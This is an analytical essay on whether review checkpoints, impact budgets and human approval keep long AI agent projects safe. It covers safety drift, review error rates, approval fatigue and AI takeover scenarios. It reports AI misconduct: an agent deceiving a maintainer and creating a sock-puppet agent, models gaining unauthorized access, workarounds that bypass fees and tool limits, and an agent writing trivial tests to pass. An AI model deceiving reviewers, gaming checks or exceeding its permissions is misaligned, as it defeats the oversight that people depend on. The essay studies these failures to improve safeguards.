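In *Scheming AIs*, Joe Carlsmith examines how an agent could develop goals that extend beyond the episode, the period whose consequences can affect its training. Training penalizes an agent for giving up reward within the episode for the sake of something later, whether the episode lasts five minutes or a month. This is the basic reason to expect an agent's goals to end with the episode. Carlsmith nevertheless suspects that longer episodes make longer-term goals more likely, because they give the agent more practice at thinking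 about distant consequences, though he admits this is partly a hazy intuition.

MONA is closer to another case that Carlsmith considers, in which developers use short episodes but reward each action according to its expected long-run effects. Suppose a company trains an agent this way to increase the company's long-term profits. An agent that cares about those profits would earn high rewards, but so would one that cares only about the evaluator's opinion. If training produces the first kind, the agent's goal includes outcomes that occur too late for training to reward or punish directly.

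The evaluator may also have trouble telling one long-term goal from another. It might judge that a plan will probably make the company successful in three years, but be unable to tell whether the plan will also harm other people. Someone who waited three years and looked at the results would know. Carlsmith thinks this difficulty makes it easier to instill a dangerous goal by accident.

This objection applies to the engineers' approval, which is the part of MONA that makes the agent useful. The better the engineers judge what will help the finished network, the more their approval rewards an agent that cares about the finished network. Such an agent could behave well throughout training and later start preparing for approvals still many steps away. MONA would discourage this only to the extent that the preparations appeared during training and the engineers rated them poorly.

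An agent can also get a long-term goal from its instructions. Carlsmith notes that developers may build agents from language models and have them pursue users' long-term goals, even though nobody trained the models on whether they reached those goals. If the agent in the electricity project can read the whole 200-step plan, it may work toward step 200 even if its training horizon was short. The engineers could show it only the current step, but they would then have to check for themselves that each step fits with the next.

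Researchers have begun to measure how language models weigh the present against the future. Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) found in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* that language models discount the future several times less steeply than people do. This preference varied with context, so a model that seems short-sighted in one setting may not be in another.

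In *Intertemporal Preference Steering in Qwen3 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Mráz and Shenk (2026) looked for this preference inside Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model. They found a pattern of internal activity that distinguished short-term from long-term choices. Strengthening or weakening it made the model much more or much less willing to wait for a larger payment. Engineers might eventually use such methods to check an agent's horizon before a project begins. But choosing between payments is very different from preparing for an approval 50 steps away. Neither experiment tested whether training on short tasks produces short-term goals.

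## What human approval adds at a checkpoint

When an agent looks only as far ahead as the next checkpoint, the people who approve its steps have to consider the long-term effects. How much safety they add depends on which questions they answer when they approve each step.

### Four questions for the board

At each checkpoint in the electricity project, the review board could ask about:

- Budget: did the last step stay within its limit?
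- Next step: is the proposed work acceptable?
- Total: is the combined effect of all the steps acceptable?
- Destination: do people still want the finished network?

In the simplest form of the loop, the board asks only about the budget and the next step. It could answer both questions correctly at all 199 checkpoints and still allow a total impact it would not have accepted, as in the drift example, where the damage became irreversible at step 150.

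*SafetyDrift* (2026) formally defines this pattern for AI agents that use software tools. Safety drift occurs when every action is safe in its immediate context but the whole sequence breaks a safety rule. For example, an agent that reads an internal document containing passwords and then sends an email can leak the passwords. Checking each action more accurately wouldn't help, because each is harmless alone. A board that judges steps one at a time has the same problem.

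Even if the project's total impact is harmless, people may no longer want its result. If each step took a month, the project would take almost 17 years. By the tenth year, most households might have solar panels and batteries, and the country might need a different kind of network from the one the board originally chose. The agent's reports might not mention this, because the change happened outside the project.

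The board also has to ask about the total early enough. If it first asks at step 150 whether the country depends too heavily on the agent's software, it may get the right answer too late to act on it. It would do better to ask at step 100 what the total will be by step 150.

The survey *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) recommends keeping both kinds of record. Counts of violations at each step help engineers find faults, while figures for whole runs are a better basis for deciding whether to release a system in a high-risk field. An agent can look safe on average on long tasks and still cause rare, catastrophic chains of events. The survey also suggests recording how many steps pass before the first violation, to distinguish agents that fail immediately from those that go wrong gradually.

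A limit on a project's total risk can require each step to be far safer than seems necessary when the step is judged alone. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) describes an invented company that uses a coding agent for three months. Unacceptable harm includes any death or a loss of more than $10 million, counted over the lifetime of every product the company makes with the agent. The company aims to keep the probability of such harm from malicious people below 1 in 20,000. If the electricity board adopted that figure for its whole project and divided it equally among 200 steps, each step could carry a risk of only 1 in 4 million. A risk of 1 in 10,000 per step might sound safe, but it adds up to about 2 percent over the project.

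Dividing the risk this way assumes that each possible disaster belongs to one step. The coding example assigns disasters with several causes to their main cause, but nobody has yet tested this rule on such cases. Drift has no main cause, since all 150 steps contribute equally to it.

### Why checkpoints could keep the total safe

Turner told Filan (2021), host of the AI safety podcast AXRP, that early work on AUP introduced a useful way to think about people giving an agent a goal, watching it start work and correcting it when it makes a mistake. They want this process to go well over time even if the original goal was wrong. As long as they can still correct the agent, and it can still do what they really want, there is a limit to how badly things can turn out.

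Checkpoints let engineers fix a software fault that shows up in one town before the agent reaches the next. The engineers also learn what kinds of mistakes the agent makes, so they know what to look for later. They are never more than one step from a chance to halt the agent. If the agent has a bad goal that nobody has noticed, it can move the world only one unit toward that goal before the board meets again.

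A checkpoint's value also depends on when signs of trouble appear. *StepSafe* (2026) distinguishes the step at which a risk first becomes visible from the last step at which intervening still prevents the harm. Existing training data for safety monitors usually records whether a run was unsafe, but not when either point occurred. A checkpoint has to fall between them to be useful. If a fault becomes visible two weeks before it does irreversible damage, a board that meets monthly has only about an even chance of meeting in time, while a board that meets weekly would always have at least one chance to act. This is a good argument for short steps, even if the project's total impact stays the same.

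### Approval incentives

The prospect of a review may also change what the agent does beforehand. A shutdown would take away nearly all of the agent's ability to achieve other goals, so AUP penalizes any action that makes a shutdown more or less likely.

Turner illustrated this with an agent that expects a human to switch it off with 95 percent probability. If it disabled the switch, its prospects on each of the three goals on its list would rise from 0 to 1 in those 95 percent of cases, so the penalty would be 0.95. With a budget of 0.5, that penalty would lower the agent's score by 1.9 points. No task is worth more than 1 point, so the agent leaves the switch alone.

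The same calculation gives the agent a reason to avoid actions people would object to, even though nobody has given it a list of their values. Suppose people commit to switching it off during the project only if they see it behave badly. An action that would raise the chance of a shutdown by 10 percentage points then carries a penalty of about 0.1, which subtracts 0.2 points at the same budget. Turner called this "approval incentives" and speculated that it would make agents dramatically less likely to do things people disapprove of. The penalty also applies to actions that lower the chance of a shutdown, so it should discourage an agent from manipulating the board into keeping it switched on.

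Approval incentives are hard to combine with checkpoints, though, because they work best when people promise to switch off the agent only for bad behavior. Suppose the board would switch the agent off 30 percent of the time after an idle month, but only 5 percent of the time after a successful one. Doing its job would lower the chance of a shutdown by 25 percentage points and use up half of an impact budget of 0.5. Turner noticed a similar problem with natural disasters. For the incentive to work, people would have to leave the agent on if it failed to prevent a disaster and switch it off only if it caused one.

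A board that strictly kept such a promise couldn't switch off the agent just because the country no longer wanted the network. But it could still end the project if it left the agent on for other work.

Turner also pointed out that the agent might still do small bad things if it were practically certain that nobody would find out. A critic on LessWrong argued that the incentive depends on the approval people actually give, rather than what they would give if they knew everything, so an agent could even cause a natural disaster if people didn't realize it was responsible. Turner replied that the agent would usually face some risk of discovery, and suspected that even a modest risk would deter it. The critic thought that most machine learning systems were too opaque for people to count on this.

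The caveat matters a great deal for a long project, because a harm small enough to escape notice at one checkpoint also fits within the budget, and the agent can repeat it at every step. Approval incentives do much less to discourage mistakes that a board would miss than mistakes it would probably catch anyway.

### Why checkpoints may only slow the damage

Paul Christiano, who helped invent the method of training AI from human feedback, doubted in 2018 that disasters would score higher on an impact measure than the outcomes people want. He expected people to use AI to negotiate agreements, improve institutions and manage new technologies, which would all change the world a great deal. In the bad version, the world becomes steadily faster and more complicated until people can't get anything done without AI and lose the ability to choose their future. Christiano thought this would probably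 happen gradually, over months or years. If both futures involve enormous change, measuring the amount of change may not distinguish them.

In the invented figures for the electricity project, the work people asked for adds up to 100 units of impact over 200 steps, while the drift becomes irreversible at 60. A limit on overall impact low enough to rule out 60 units of drift would also rule out the project. The board has to know what kind of change it is looking at, and it can't learn that from a single number for impact.

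Christiano did see a use for low-impact AI if people could build transformative AI but had agreed not to, and mainly feared transforming the world by accident. He considered that situation coherent but unlikely.

Turner replied that a good measure would at least limit each agent to pushing the world a small amount in any direction. A sudden gain in one agent's abilities wouldn't take people by surprise, and events would develop more slowly. Low-impact agents might also answer technical questions that help researchers give later systems better goals, although Turner conceded that using the answers might not be low-impact. These benefits are real, but Turner didn't explain in the reply how people would notice a gradual loss of direction. Turner later listed this problem among the reasons not to be very excited about using impact measures to restrain advanced AI.

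*What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) describes how machine learning could cause a "slow-rolling catastrophe" by making people better at getting what they can measure. A board that tracked outages, costs and budget use might see all three improve every year while the country lost the ability to run its own network.

His 2021 story, *Another (outer) alignment failure story*, shows how this could happen even with frequent corrections. AI systems run factories, investments and defense, and people gradually stop understanding the plans and judge them by results. Some of the results turn out to be false. A financial adviser puts a client's money into a Ponzi scheme, and a factory colludes with its auditors. Each time, people respond sensibly by adding audits, cameras and penalties for fraud that comes to light later. For a while they could still shut everything down, but any country that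 stopped alone would fall behind its rivals militarily. Eventually the machines take control of the sensors, so the reports look perfect.

Christiano wrote that the technical problem in his story was harder than he expected the real one to be, so the story isn't a forecast. But it shows that people can correct every error they find and still lose control if their understanding falls behind the systems they are checking.

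A project can also have effects through what people learn from it. A commenter on Turner's AXRP interview asked whether "low impact" still means anything if people eventually use the results to build high-impact AI. Turner thought it did, because if the agent leaves people as able to achieve their goals as before, they are responsible for anything dangerous they later build.

The commenter replied that this depends on whether one considers everything people could do or only what they are likely to do. For example, after 200 successful steps, the government might predictably give the agent's successor control of water and gas with no checkpoints. The country could have chosen otherwise, so in one sense the agent took nothing away from it. Turner's answer is reasonable as an account of blame, but a board that wants to prevent a disaster also has to consider how people will probably use its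 approvals.

For small deployments, Turner accepted letting an agent make mistakes and then correcting it, as with a warehouse robot that wanders off instead of smashing furniture. Turner was not optimistic about this approach for very powerful AI.

### How review errors add up

Even a board that asks all the right questions will sometimes be wrong. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose that 1 in 100 proposed steps would do serious harm, and that the board misses 1 in 10 of those. One step in 1,000 is then both harmful and approved. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one harmful step passes in n steps is

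1 − (1 − 0.01 × 0.1)ⁿ = 1 − 0.999ⁿ

| Share of harmful steps that the board misses | Chance over 200 steps | Chance over 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| All of them (no review) | 87% | More than 99.9% |
| 1 in 10 | 18% | 63% |
| 1 in 100 | 2% | 10% |

Review greatly reduces the chance that at least one harmful step gets through, but if the error rates stay the same, that chance approaches 100 percent as the number of steps grows. Splitting the same work into smaller steps doesn't necessarily lower it. With 400 steps instead of 200, the chance stays at about 18 percent if each smaller step is half as likely to be harmful, and rises to 33 percent if each is just as likely. Each mistake may do less damage, though, because the steps are smaller.

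Learning changes the result much more. Suppose the engineers find the causes of the harmful proposals and halve their frequency every 50 steps, while the board still misses 1 in 10. The chance that the board approves at least one harmful proposal is about 9 percent over 200 steps, and it stays below 10 percent however long the project lasts. This is the best numerical argument that checkpoints can keep a long project safe. It holds only if the agent's error rate keeps falling, which may not happen if the work gets harder or a new model takes over.

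The table also assumes that missing one step doesn't change the chance of missing the next. *Shared blind spots*, kinds of harm that several reviewers all fail to recognize, violate this assumption in two ways.

Shared blind spots make extra reviewers less useful. Two reviewers who each miss 1 in 10 harmful steps, independently of each other, will both miss only 1 in 100. If half of what each one misses is of a kind that neither can recognize, they will both miss about 1 in 19, and the chance of a harmful step passing in 200 steps rises from 2 percent to 10 percent. Adding more reviewers with the same blind spot could not bring that chance below about 9.5 percent.

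Shared blind spots also make the same mistake recur. Suppose there is a 1 in 10 chance that the board can't recognize the kind of harm this agent does, and that it otherwise catches everything. On average it still misses 1 in 10 harmful steps. Over 1,000 steps, the chance that at least one harmful step passes is 10 percent, compared with 63 percent if the errors are independent. But when the board fails, about 10 harmful steps pass instead of one or two. If eight are enough to cause irreversible damage, the chance of that damage is about 8 percent, compared with roughly 1 in 100,000 for independent errors. A board with a shared blind spot could therefore have a better record than other boards and still be much more likely to allow a cumulative disaster.

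An agent may also look for the board's weaknesses. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports an example that Christiano gave in a public lecture. During a safety evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute, an agent based on Anthropic's Claude needed a human maintainer to accept its harmful code. It tried to deceive the maintainer, and it created a second agent that posed as a user and supported the request. A miss rate that the engineers measured on honest mistakes would greatly understate how often such an agent could get past the board.

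None of these calculations include drift, because they count only harm that belongs to a particular step.

### What extra time is worth

Checkpoints may still be worth having even if they only slow the damage. Christiano thought the events in his 2021 story would be "significantly less scary" if AI developed much more slowly, mostly because people would have time to solve the problems. In the electricity project, the country could use the time to train new operators, write better tests for the agent's software or reconsider the whole plan. The delay helps only if someone does these things. If nobody trains new operators, losing the old ones over 12 years instead of two only postpones the shortage.

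The delay also comes from the review, not the impact budget. The budget limits how much the agent changes between checkpoints, but not how soon it reaches the next one. If each step took an hour and an automated reviewer approved it immediately, the agent could finish all 200 steps in just over eight days without exceeding its budget. A board that wants time to learn would need to set a minimum length for each step as well as a maximum impact.

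Slowing one agent doesn't slow the others. Turner told Filan that even if researchers built a reliable control for an AI's impact, competition would push companies to allow a little more impact. Since many companies would decide this separately, the least cautious one could cause a disaster for everybody, and Turner expected somebody to allow too much. A national electricity network may face little of this pressure because it has no direct competitor, but companies that develop AI or sell software do face it.

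Christiano's recent views make the time seem shorter and harder to get. In *Paul Christiano*, an interview by Patel (2026), he estimated a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers don't slow down. He also worried that slowing down partway through would be very harmful, in part because others might steal the systems or the techniques for building them. He thought developers' risk assessment methods and the institutions that govern AI were probably not mature enough to detect when things started to go wrong. On this view, a board might have the formal power to halt but be unable to use it without serious harm.

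### What each case depends on

Checkpoints can keep the total impact safe only if harmful effects become visible in time. An outage is easy to see, but a gradual loss of the staff's skills may not show until the first emergency. The board could detect this loss sooner by having the staff run one region by hand every year. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* notes that small early errors may surface only many steps later, so a clean report on the latest step is weak evidence that the earlier steps were sound.

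The board also needs to be able to undo the damage it finds. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* sorts actions by whether anyone can undo them and by how much damage they would do if they were wrong. A halt prevents further damage, but it doesn't bring back operators who have retired. In the extreme case, an AI takeover, halts stop working and further checkpoints are useless. Wells (2026) reports in *Driverless* that Christiano defines a takeover as a situation in which AI systems "call the shots" and anyone who tried to stop them would be as ineffective as a private citizen trying to stop the US military.

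Independent review matters because the agent writes the report on its own work and has an interest in how it reads. Inspectors need their own measurements, and their training and methods should differ enough that they don't all miss the same thing.

If effects are prompt, visible and easy to undo, the board can do fairly well without understanding the agent's plan, because it can try each step and reverse the bad ones. When effects are late or permanent, the board has to predict them, which requires understanding the plan. Christiano, in *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, agreed with an audience member that people have a better chance of understanding AI systems if there are fewer of them and more human work goes into each deployment. The electricity project might meet both conditions, since it has one agent and a full-time board. But Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks,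 compared people supervising a much more intelligent system to a five-year-old supervising a tough adult.

Checkpoints could merely slow the damage even if some of these conditions hold. This would happen if one kind of harm stayed hidden or misunderstood until it was irreversible, and the agent's steps kept adding to it. The board could catch every other mistake and still only delay the same outcome.

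## How well people judge a long series of small steps

A board can only stop drift that it notices, and slow change is easy to miss when each report looks much like the last. By step 100, the network that the board regards as normal is largely the agent's work. People might therefore approve in small steps a change that they would have refused as a single proposal. The experiment that tested this most directly has since failed to replicate, so most of the usable evidence comes from programmers who approve the actions of coding agents.

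### Estimates that creep upward

In *When misconduct goes unnoticed*, Gino and Bazerman (2009) asked people to judge estimates of how much money was in a jar of pennies. Their first study had 76 participants, mostly students. Each saw 16 photographs, one per round, with an estimate below each. To accept an estimate, participants had to sign a statement that they honestly believed it was within 10 percent of the true amount.

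The jars always held about $10. Half of the participants saw accurate estimates for ten rounds, and then the estimates jumped to about $14 and stayed there. For the other half, the estimates rose by about 40 cents a round until they also reached $14 in round 11. From then on, both groups saw the same inflated estimates, so the only difference was whether the estimates had risen suddenly or gradually.

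The payments put participants in the position of an auditor whose client pays the fees. Participants earned 4 percent of every estimate they accepted and nothing for those they rejected. A computer checked one round in ten and took away $5 if the participant had accepted an estimate that was too far off. Accepting a $14 estimate that was too far off therefore paid 56 cents but cost an average of 50 cents in penalties, a gain of at most 6 cents.

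Gino and Bazerman reported that people accepted far more of the inflated estimates after a gradual rise. They reported the same pattern in three more studies:

| Study | Participants | How approvers earned money | Accepted after a gradual rise | Accepted after a sudden jump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76 | More for accepting | 52% | 24% |
| 2 | 74 | More for accepting | 43% | 12% |
| 3, with incentives | 73 | More for accepting | 56% | 32% |
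| 3, without incentives | 75 | Fixed fee | 31% | 16% |
| 4 | 65 | $1 for each correct judgment | 19% | 3% |

The fourth study most closely resembles a review board, because its participants gained only by being right. The second study also tested whether the gradual rise had changed people's perception of the amount. After 12 rounds, participants estimated the contents of four jars themselves. Those who had seen the gradual rise guessed $11.14 on average, and those who had seen the jump $10.23. On these figures, the gradual rise increased people's own estimates by about a dollar, much less than the $4 error they were accepting.

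Some results in the paper fit its explanation poorly. In the first study, acceptance in the gradual group rose from 26 percent in round 11 to 61 percent in round 12, but the estimate had already stopped rising, so getting used to small increases doesn't explain the change. Acceptance in the other group also rose, from 3 percent right after the jump to 37 percent five rounds later, which would mean people can get used to a sudden change too.

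### A failed replication

These numbers are no longer good evidence. Many Co-Authors is a website where researchers who published with Francesca Gino record who handled the data. Max Bazerman wrote there in February 2025 that he had taken part in a direct replication of a representative study from the paper, but it had not confirmed the original results. He no longer stands by the paper's claims. According to the same page, Gino was involved in collecting the data for all four studies, and Bazerman never had access to the raw data and lacks what he would need to reproduce the results.

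The agreement between the four studies is therefore not very reassuring, and 52 and 24 percent are not a sound basis for predicting how a board would behave. The failed replication leaves the question of how well people notice slow change about as open as it was before 2009, but it doesn't show that they notice it well.

Even a sound result would have been hard to apply to the electricity project. The participants spent a few seconds on each photograph and got no feedback until the end, whereas a board has weeks and can compare its first report with its latest. But a jar of pennies is easy to understand, and few people can judge how much a country depends on a piece of software.

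Big Think describes an experiment on people's own cheating. Half of the participants cheated when it earned them 25 cents a problem, and 60 percent cheated by the final round, when it earned $2.50. Among people who had no chance to cheat in the earlier rounds, only about 30 percent cheated for $2.50. In UNC Kenan-Flagler's *Caution small ethical lapses lead to a slippery slope*, the researchers Snyder and Christian attribute such patterns to rationalization, because someone who has excused a small lapse finds it easier to excuse a slightly larger one.

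This is only indirectly relevant, because a board judges someone else's work. It could still matter after a board has approved something doubtful. Refusing a similar step later would mean admitting that the earlier approval was a mistake, so the members have a reason to find the new step acceptable.

### Approving by habit

Coding agents provide far more data on approval, although most of it comes from one company. Claude Code used to ask by default before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says this led to "approval fatigue", where people who keep clicking "approve" stop paying close attention to what they are approving.

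Similarly, hospital doctors who see too many medication warnings start to dismiss them by reflex. People who work with a usually reliable machine also tend to accept its advice without checking it, which psychologists call *automation bias*. A board that meets once a month won't tire like a programmer on the fiftieth request of the afternoon, but automation bias doesn't depend on tiredness. After reading 100 satisfactory reports, the board may well expect the next one to be satisfactory too.

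Users approve 97 percent of Claude Code's permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion* discusses an earlier figure of 93 percent. Neither rate is strong evidence of how well users judge the requests. If 1 request in 1,000 were harmful, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9 percent of them.

Claude Code users reject 39 percent of plans for a whole piece of work, compared with 3 percent of single commands. Reauthorization at a checkpoint is more like approving a plan than approving a single command, so the higher rate is mildly encouraging, because people evidently read plans and push back. But they may reject a plan because they prefer another design, and the figure doesn't measure how many harmful plans they accept.

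### One dangerous command

To measure how many harmful requests people catch, researchers have to know which requests are harmful. Anthropic therefore hired 1,053 professional testers through an outside firm and gave them coding work in a test environment. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, which did not run even if the tester approved it.

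The testers rejected the command 13.6 percent of the time. Anthropic also gave the same commands to "auto mode", in which a separate AI model checks each action before it runs, and this check blocked 89 percent of them. The published totals are enough to work out how the two overlapped:

| | Automatic check blocked it | Automatic check allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

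If each command had needed approval from both the tester and the automatic check, the two together would have stopped 943 commands, compared with 937 for the check alone. The tester would therefore have added about half a percentage point of protection, partly because the two tended to miss the same commands. Testers caught 15 percent of the commands that the check blocked, but only 5 percent of those it allowed.

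The testers also got worse as a session went on. They caught about 17 percent of the dangerous commands that appeared early and about 5 percent of those that came after 50 or more other requests.

These results count against relying on a person to approve every action, but there are reasons not to treat 13.6 percent as a general estimate. Anthropic published the study to justify making auto mode the default. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they would lose nothing if a command deleted something. A programmer whose own files were at risk might have been more careful. A review board would have more time and better information than either.

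In another way, the testers had the easier job, because the danger was in a single command that an expert could recognize on sight. The electricity board could study one step of the drift for a month and find nothing wrong with it.

The automatic check has the same limitation. It evaluates one action at a time, and Anthropic designed it to block actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment. A slow loss of skilled staff would not look like any of these. Even after Anthropic strengthened it, the check also missed 7 percent of the artificial attacks that Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted into records of real coding sessions.

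Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Of those with manual approval, 6.3 percent contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because another AI model graded the harm and users chose their own mode, so those who approve by hand may do riskier work. Anthropic still recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, which would include a national electricity network.

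### What experienced users do

People change how they supervise an agent as they get used to it. In a study of Claude Code that Anthropic published in February 2026, as summarized on the online wiki jc-aiwiki, users with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full automatic approval about 20 percent of the time. By 750 sessions, they did so more than 40 percent of the time. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, at a rate of about 9 percent, up from 5 percent.

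These trends are compatible. CFA UK's summary of the findings, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice (update from Anthropic)*, reports that experienced users tend to stop reviewing each action, let the agent run and step in when they need to. They still supervise it, but they act after seeing a problem instead of giving permission beforehand.

This can work well for code, because a programmer can usually restore the previous version. It works badly for anything that can't be undone. It also requires someone to be watching when the problem appears, because no one approves or interrupts the agent's actions while its operator is away.

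Anthropic interprets the trend as a gradual build-up of trust. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), as published in The Greek Courier, adds that manual approval was the default, so some people may just have been changing the settings to suit themselves. There may also be a selection effect. Someone whose files the agent wrecked in the tenth session is less likely to reach the 750th, so the most experienced users could be those who have had the fewest bad surprises.

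Users have other ways to avoid approval requests. By June 2026, almost half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules that approve some commands in advance, and that share was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. Many of the rules are so broad that they effectively approve nearly anything. Anthropic also found that 62 percent of users had at some point turned off permission checks or told the agent not to ask again about commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks turned off.

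Choosing "don't ask again" permanently removes an impact budget's limit on one kind of action. The user makes that choice early, when they know least about how the agent will use the permission, and has little reason to revisit it unless something goes visibly wrong. Similarly, after approving software installations in 20 towns, the electricity board might formally give standing permission for all the others. The remaining installations would then go ahead without anyone considering the combined effect.

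### Mistakes that surface months later

Even an attentive board can judge only what it knows about when it meets. On July 18, 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 was making up example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carrying them out. One page was on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, and the model filled in the tip form, indicating that it might have information about a case. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police learned of this only when Anthropic told them on October 7, 81 days later. They then found the tip in their records. The system had marked it as spam and never forwarded it.

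*Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that Anthropic took more than two months to find out what its own model had done. If a board had been meeting monthly, it would have approved at least two further steps in that time without knowing about the tip.

The tip did little harm, which probably helps explain the delay. Nobody acted on it, so nobody complained. Drift would go unreported for the same reason. The electricity would keep working after each small loss of independence, so customers would have no reason to call.

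Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four occasions on which the company's models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during security tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation with no internet connection, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. Anthropic found three of the incidents by searching about 141,000 records of the models' work. The search missed a set of records that contained the fourth incident, which happened in January. The company came across those records in August while preparing material for METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems.

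The evidence had existed for at least six months, but nobody had looked in the right place, so better record-keeping would not have helped. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million records. An initial scan picked out 9.2 million, which Anthropic used Claude to review because no human team could have read them all. The review found no further incidents as serious as the first four. An agent that works for a month could likewise produce far more material than a board can read, and the board would have to trust another AI system to choose what to show its members.

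The false tip was one of several unintended actions that Anthropic disclosed in October. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists others, such as bypassing a fee or an access token to reach data, and using link shorteners to evade a web-fetching tool's limits. The company says the cases it has found had minimal real-world effects.

Most of them followed a pattern in which Claude, unable to complete a task as given, often looked for a way around the restriction instead of stopping. The checkpoint scheme assumes that an agent with no budget left will stop and wait. Even without a long-term plan or a wish to deceive, an agent with this habit might look for actions that its impact measure doesn't count. It would then arrive at the checkpoint with a report showing that it had stayed within budget.

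Automated monitors, which typically read an agent's actions and the reasoning text it uses to plan them, may also become less useful to reviewers. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make such monitoring possible are weakening.

### What a checkpoint costs

People skip reviews partly out of carelessness and partly because stopping takes time, and the time lost grows as agents become able to work for longer. According to jc-aiwiki, the longest stretches for which Claude Code worked without stopping, about 1 in 1,000, grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. The median was only 45 seconds and hardly changed.

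Those figures are already old. By August, Anthropic described its newer models as practical to leave running for hours on a large task. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that agents now pass hours of work to other agents.

Frequent approvals cancel much of this benefit. As Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* explains, a user whose agent keeps asking for permission can't start a large task and walk away. Suppose an agent needs eight hours of work to finish a task and asks for approval every five minutes, or 96 times. If someone answers each request in 30 seconds, the answers take only 48 minutes, but that person has to stay with the agent all day. If they do other work and take an average of 20 minutes to answer, the agent spends 32 hours waiting.

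People also have more to review. Anthropic says that its engineers now ship eight times as much code per quarter, on average, as they did from 2021 to 2025. To check every line as carefully as before, each engineer would have to spend eight times as long doing it.

Anthropic reports that among business customers who adopted auto mode, which cuts back on approvals, users submitted about 25 percent more code changes. These customers may differ from those who didn't switch, so auto mode may not have caused the whole increase. But a manager deciding whether to keep manual approvals will see the extra output every week and rarely see an accident that an approval prevented.

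### Why steps tend to grow

A simple calculation shows how the cost of review affects the size of steps. Let n be the number of steps in a project, c the cost of one review, and D the loss the team would expect if it ran the whole project without stopping. If each review catches whatever went wrong in its step, a mistake can do damage only until the next checkpoint, so the expected loss is roughly D/n. The total is

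cost = cn + D/n

which is lowest when n = √(D/c). Suppose a review costs one day of work and the expected loss without any checkpoints is equivalent to 40,000 days. The best number of steps is then 200. If each review costs four days instead, the best number falls to 100, and each step needs about twice the impact budget.

The same thing happens if the team underestimates the loss or doesn't have to bear it. A contractor who would bear only a quarter of the damage has an effective D of 10,000 days and would also choose 100 steps, even though each review still takes one day. The contractor bears every delay, but part of the damage falls on others, such as the patients of a clinic that loses power.

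The formula overstates the benefit of checkpoints because it assumes that every review works. If reviewers miss most of what goes wrong, more reviews add work but reduce the loss by less than the formula predicts, and a team that notices this will want even fewer reviews. Tired reviewers and large steps can therefore reinforce each other. People who get too many requests approve them all by reflex, then take those approvals as evidence that the requests were pointless.

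Osmani writes in *Agentic Autonomy Levels* that software engineering now centers on handing an agent a whole task with a clear goal, some constraints and a definition of "done." The person stays nearby but mostly doesn't get involved. Checking then relies on evidence the agent can produce, such as passing tests and screenshots. This evidence is useful, but in MONA's programming experiment, an agent with ordinary training learned to write trivial tests that its own program would pass.

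The gap between rejected plans and rejected commands suggests that larger steps have an advantage. People may think harder about a few substantial decisions than about hundreds of trivial ones, and drift is easier to see when more of it has built up between reports. But larger steps also give people fewer chances to stop. If the electricity board met every three months instead of every month, with a budget of three units per step, it would have 49 chances to stop instead of 149 before the damage became irreversible, and a single step could do three times as much harm before anyone reviewed it.

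## Limits on the total as well as on each step

Each approval by the electricity board resets the count of used impact, whether the board meets monthly or quarterly, so nobody has a figure for how much the whole project has changed the country. The engineers could carry something over between steps, such as a second count, an expiry date or a group of outside reviewers. Several of these changes could stop the drift well before step 150. But most of them work only if people specify which effects they want and which they don't, and early researchers hoped an impact measure would make this unnecessary.

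### A total that never resets

The simplest change is to keep two counts. The first tracks use of the budget for each step and still resets after approval, so the agent can go on working. The second adds up unintended change from the start of the project, without resetting.

In the electricity project, the drift grows by 0.4 units per step and becomes irreversible at 60. If the engineers set an alarm at 30, the second count reaches it at step 75 and the work stops. Many of the operators who can run the network by hand are still there, so the board can train more of them, put back some manual switches or redesign the remaining 125 steps.

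This works only if the engineers measure the drift correctly. If they miss part of it, the alarm comes late:

| Share of the drift they measure | Step at which the alarm sounds | Actual drift at that point |
|---|---|---|
| All | 75 | 30 |
| Three-quarters | 100 | 40 |
| Half | 150 | 60 |
| 40 percent | 188 | 75.2 |
| A quarter | Never | 80 at the end of the project |

An alarm at half the dangerous level therefore gives warning only if the engineers detect more than half of the drift. If the alarm were lowered to 15 units, they would need to detect just over a quarter, but with accurate measurements the work would stop at step 38. One compromise is to inspect at 15 units and halt the work at 30.

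The engineers also have to decide whether changes in opposite directions should cancel out. If the unintended effects went either way at random, the actual drift after 75 steps would typically be about 3.5 units, but a count that ignored direction would reach 30 and stop a harmless project. Subtracting improvements avoids this, but then the agent could retire ten more experienced operators and offset the loss with better weather forecasts. With separate totals for trained staff, manual switches and spare parts, real repairs would still count, but a gain of one kind could not offset a loss of another.

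When the alarm goes off, the project will be well under way, and its managers will have good reasons to continue. If the board raises the threshold from 30 to 60 after a short discussion, it has effectively reset the total. Repeated resets let the total grow without limit, as with Apple's daily privacy allowance. People who aren't responsible for the project's schedule should decide whether to raise the threshold.

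### Checking against the original network

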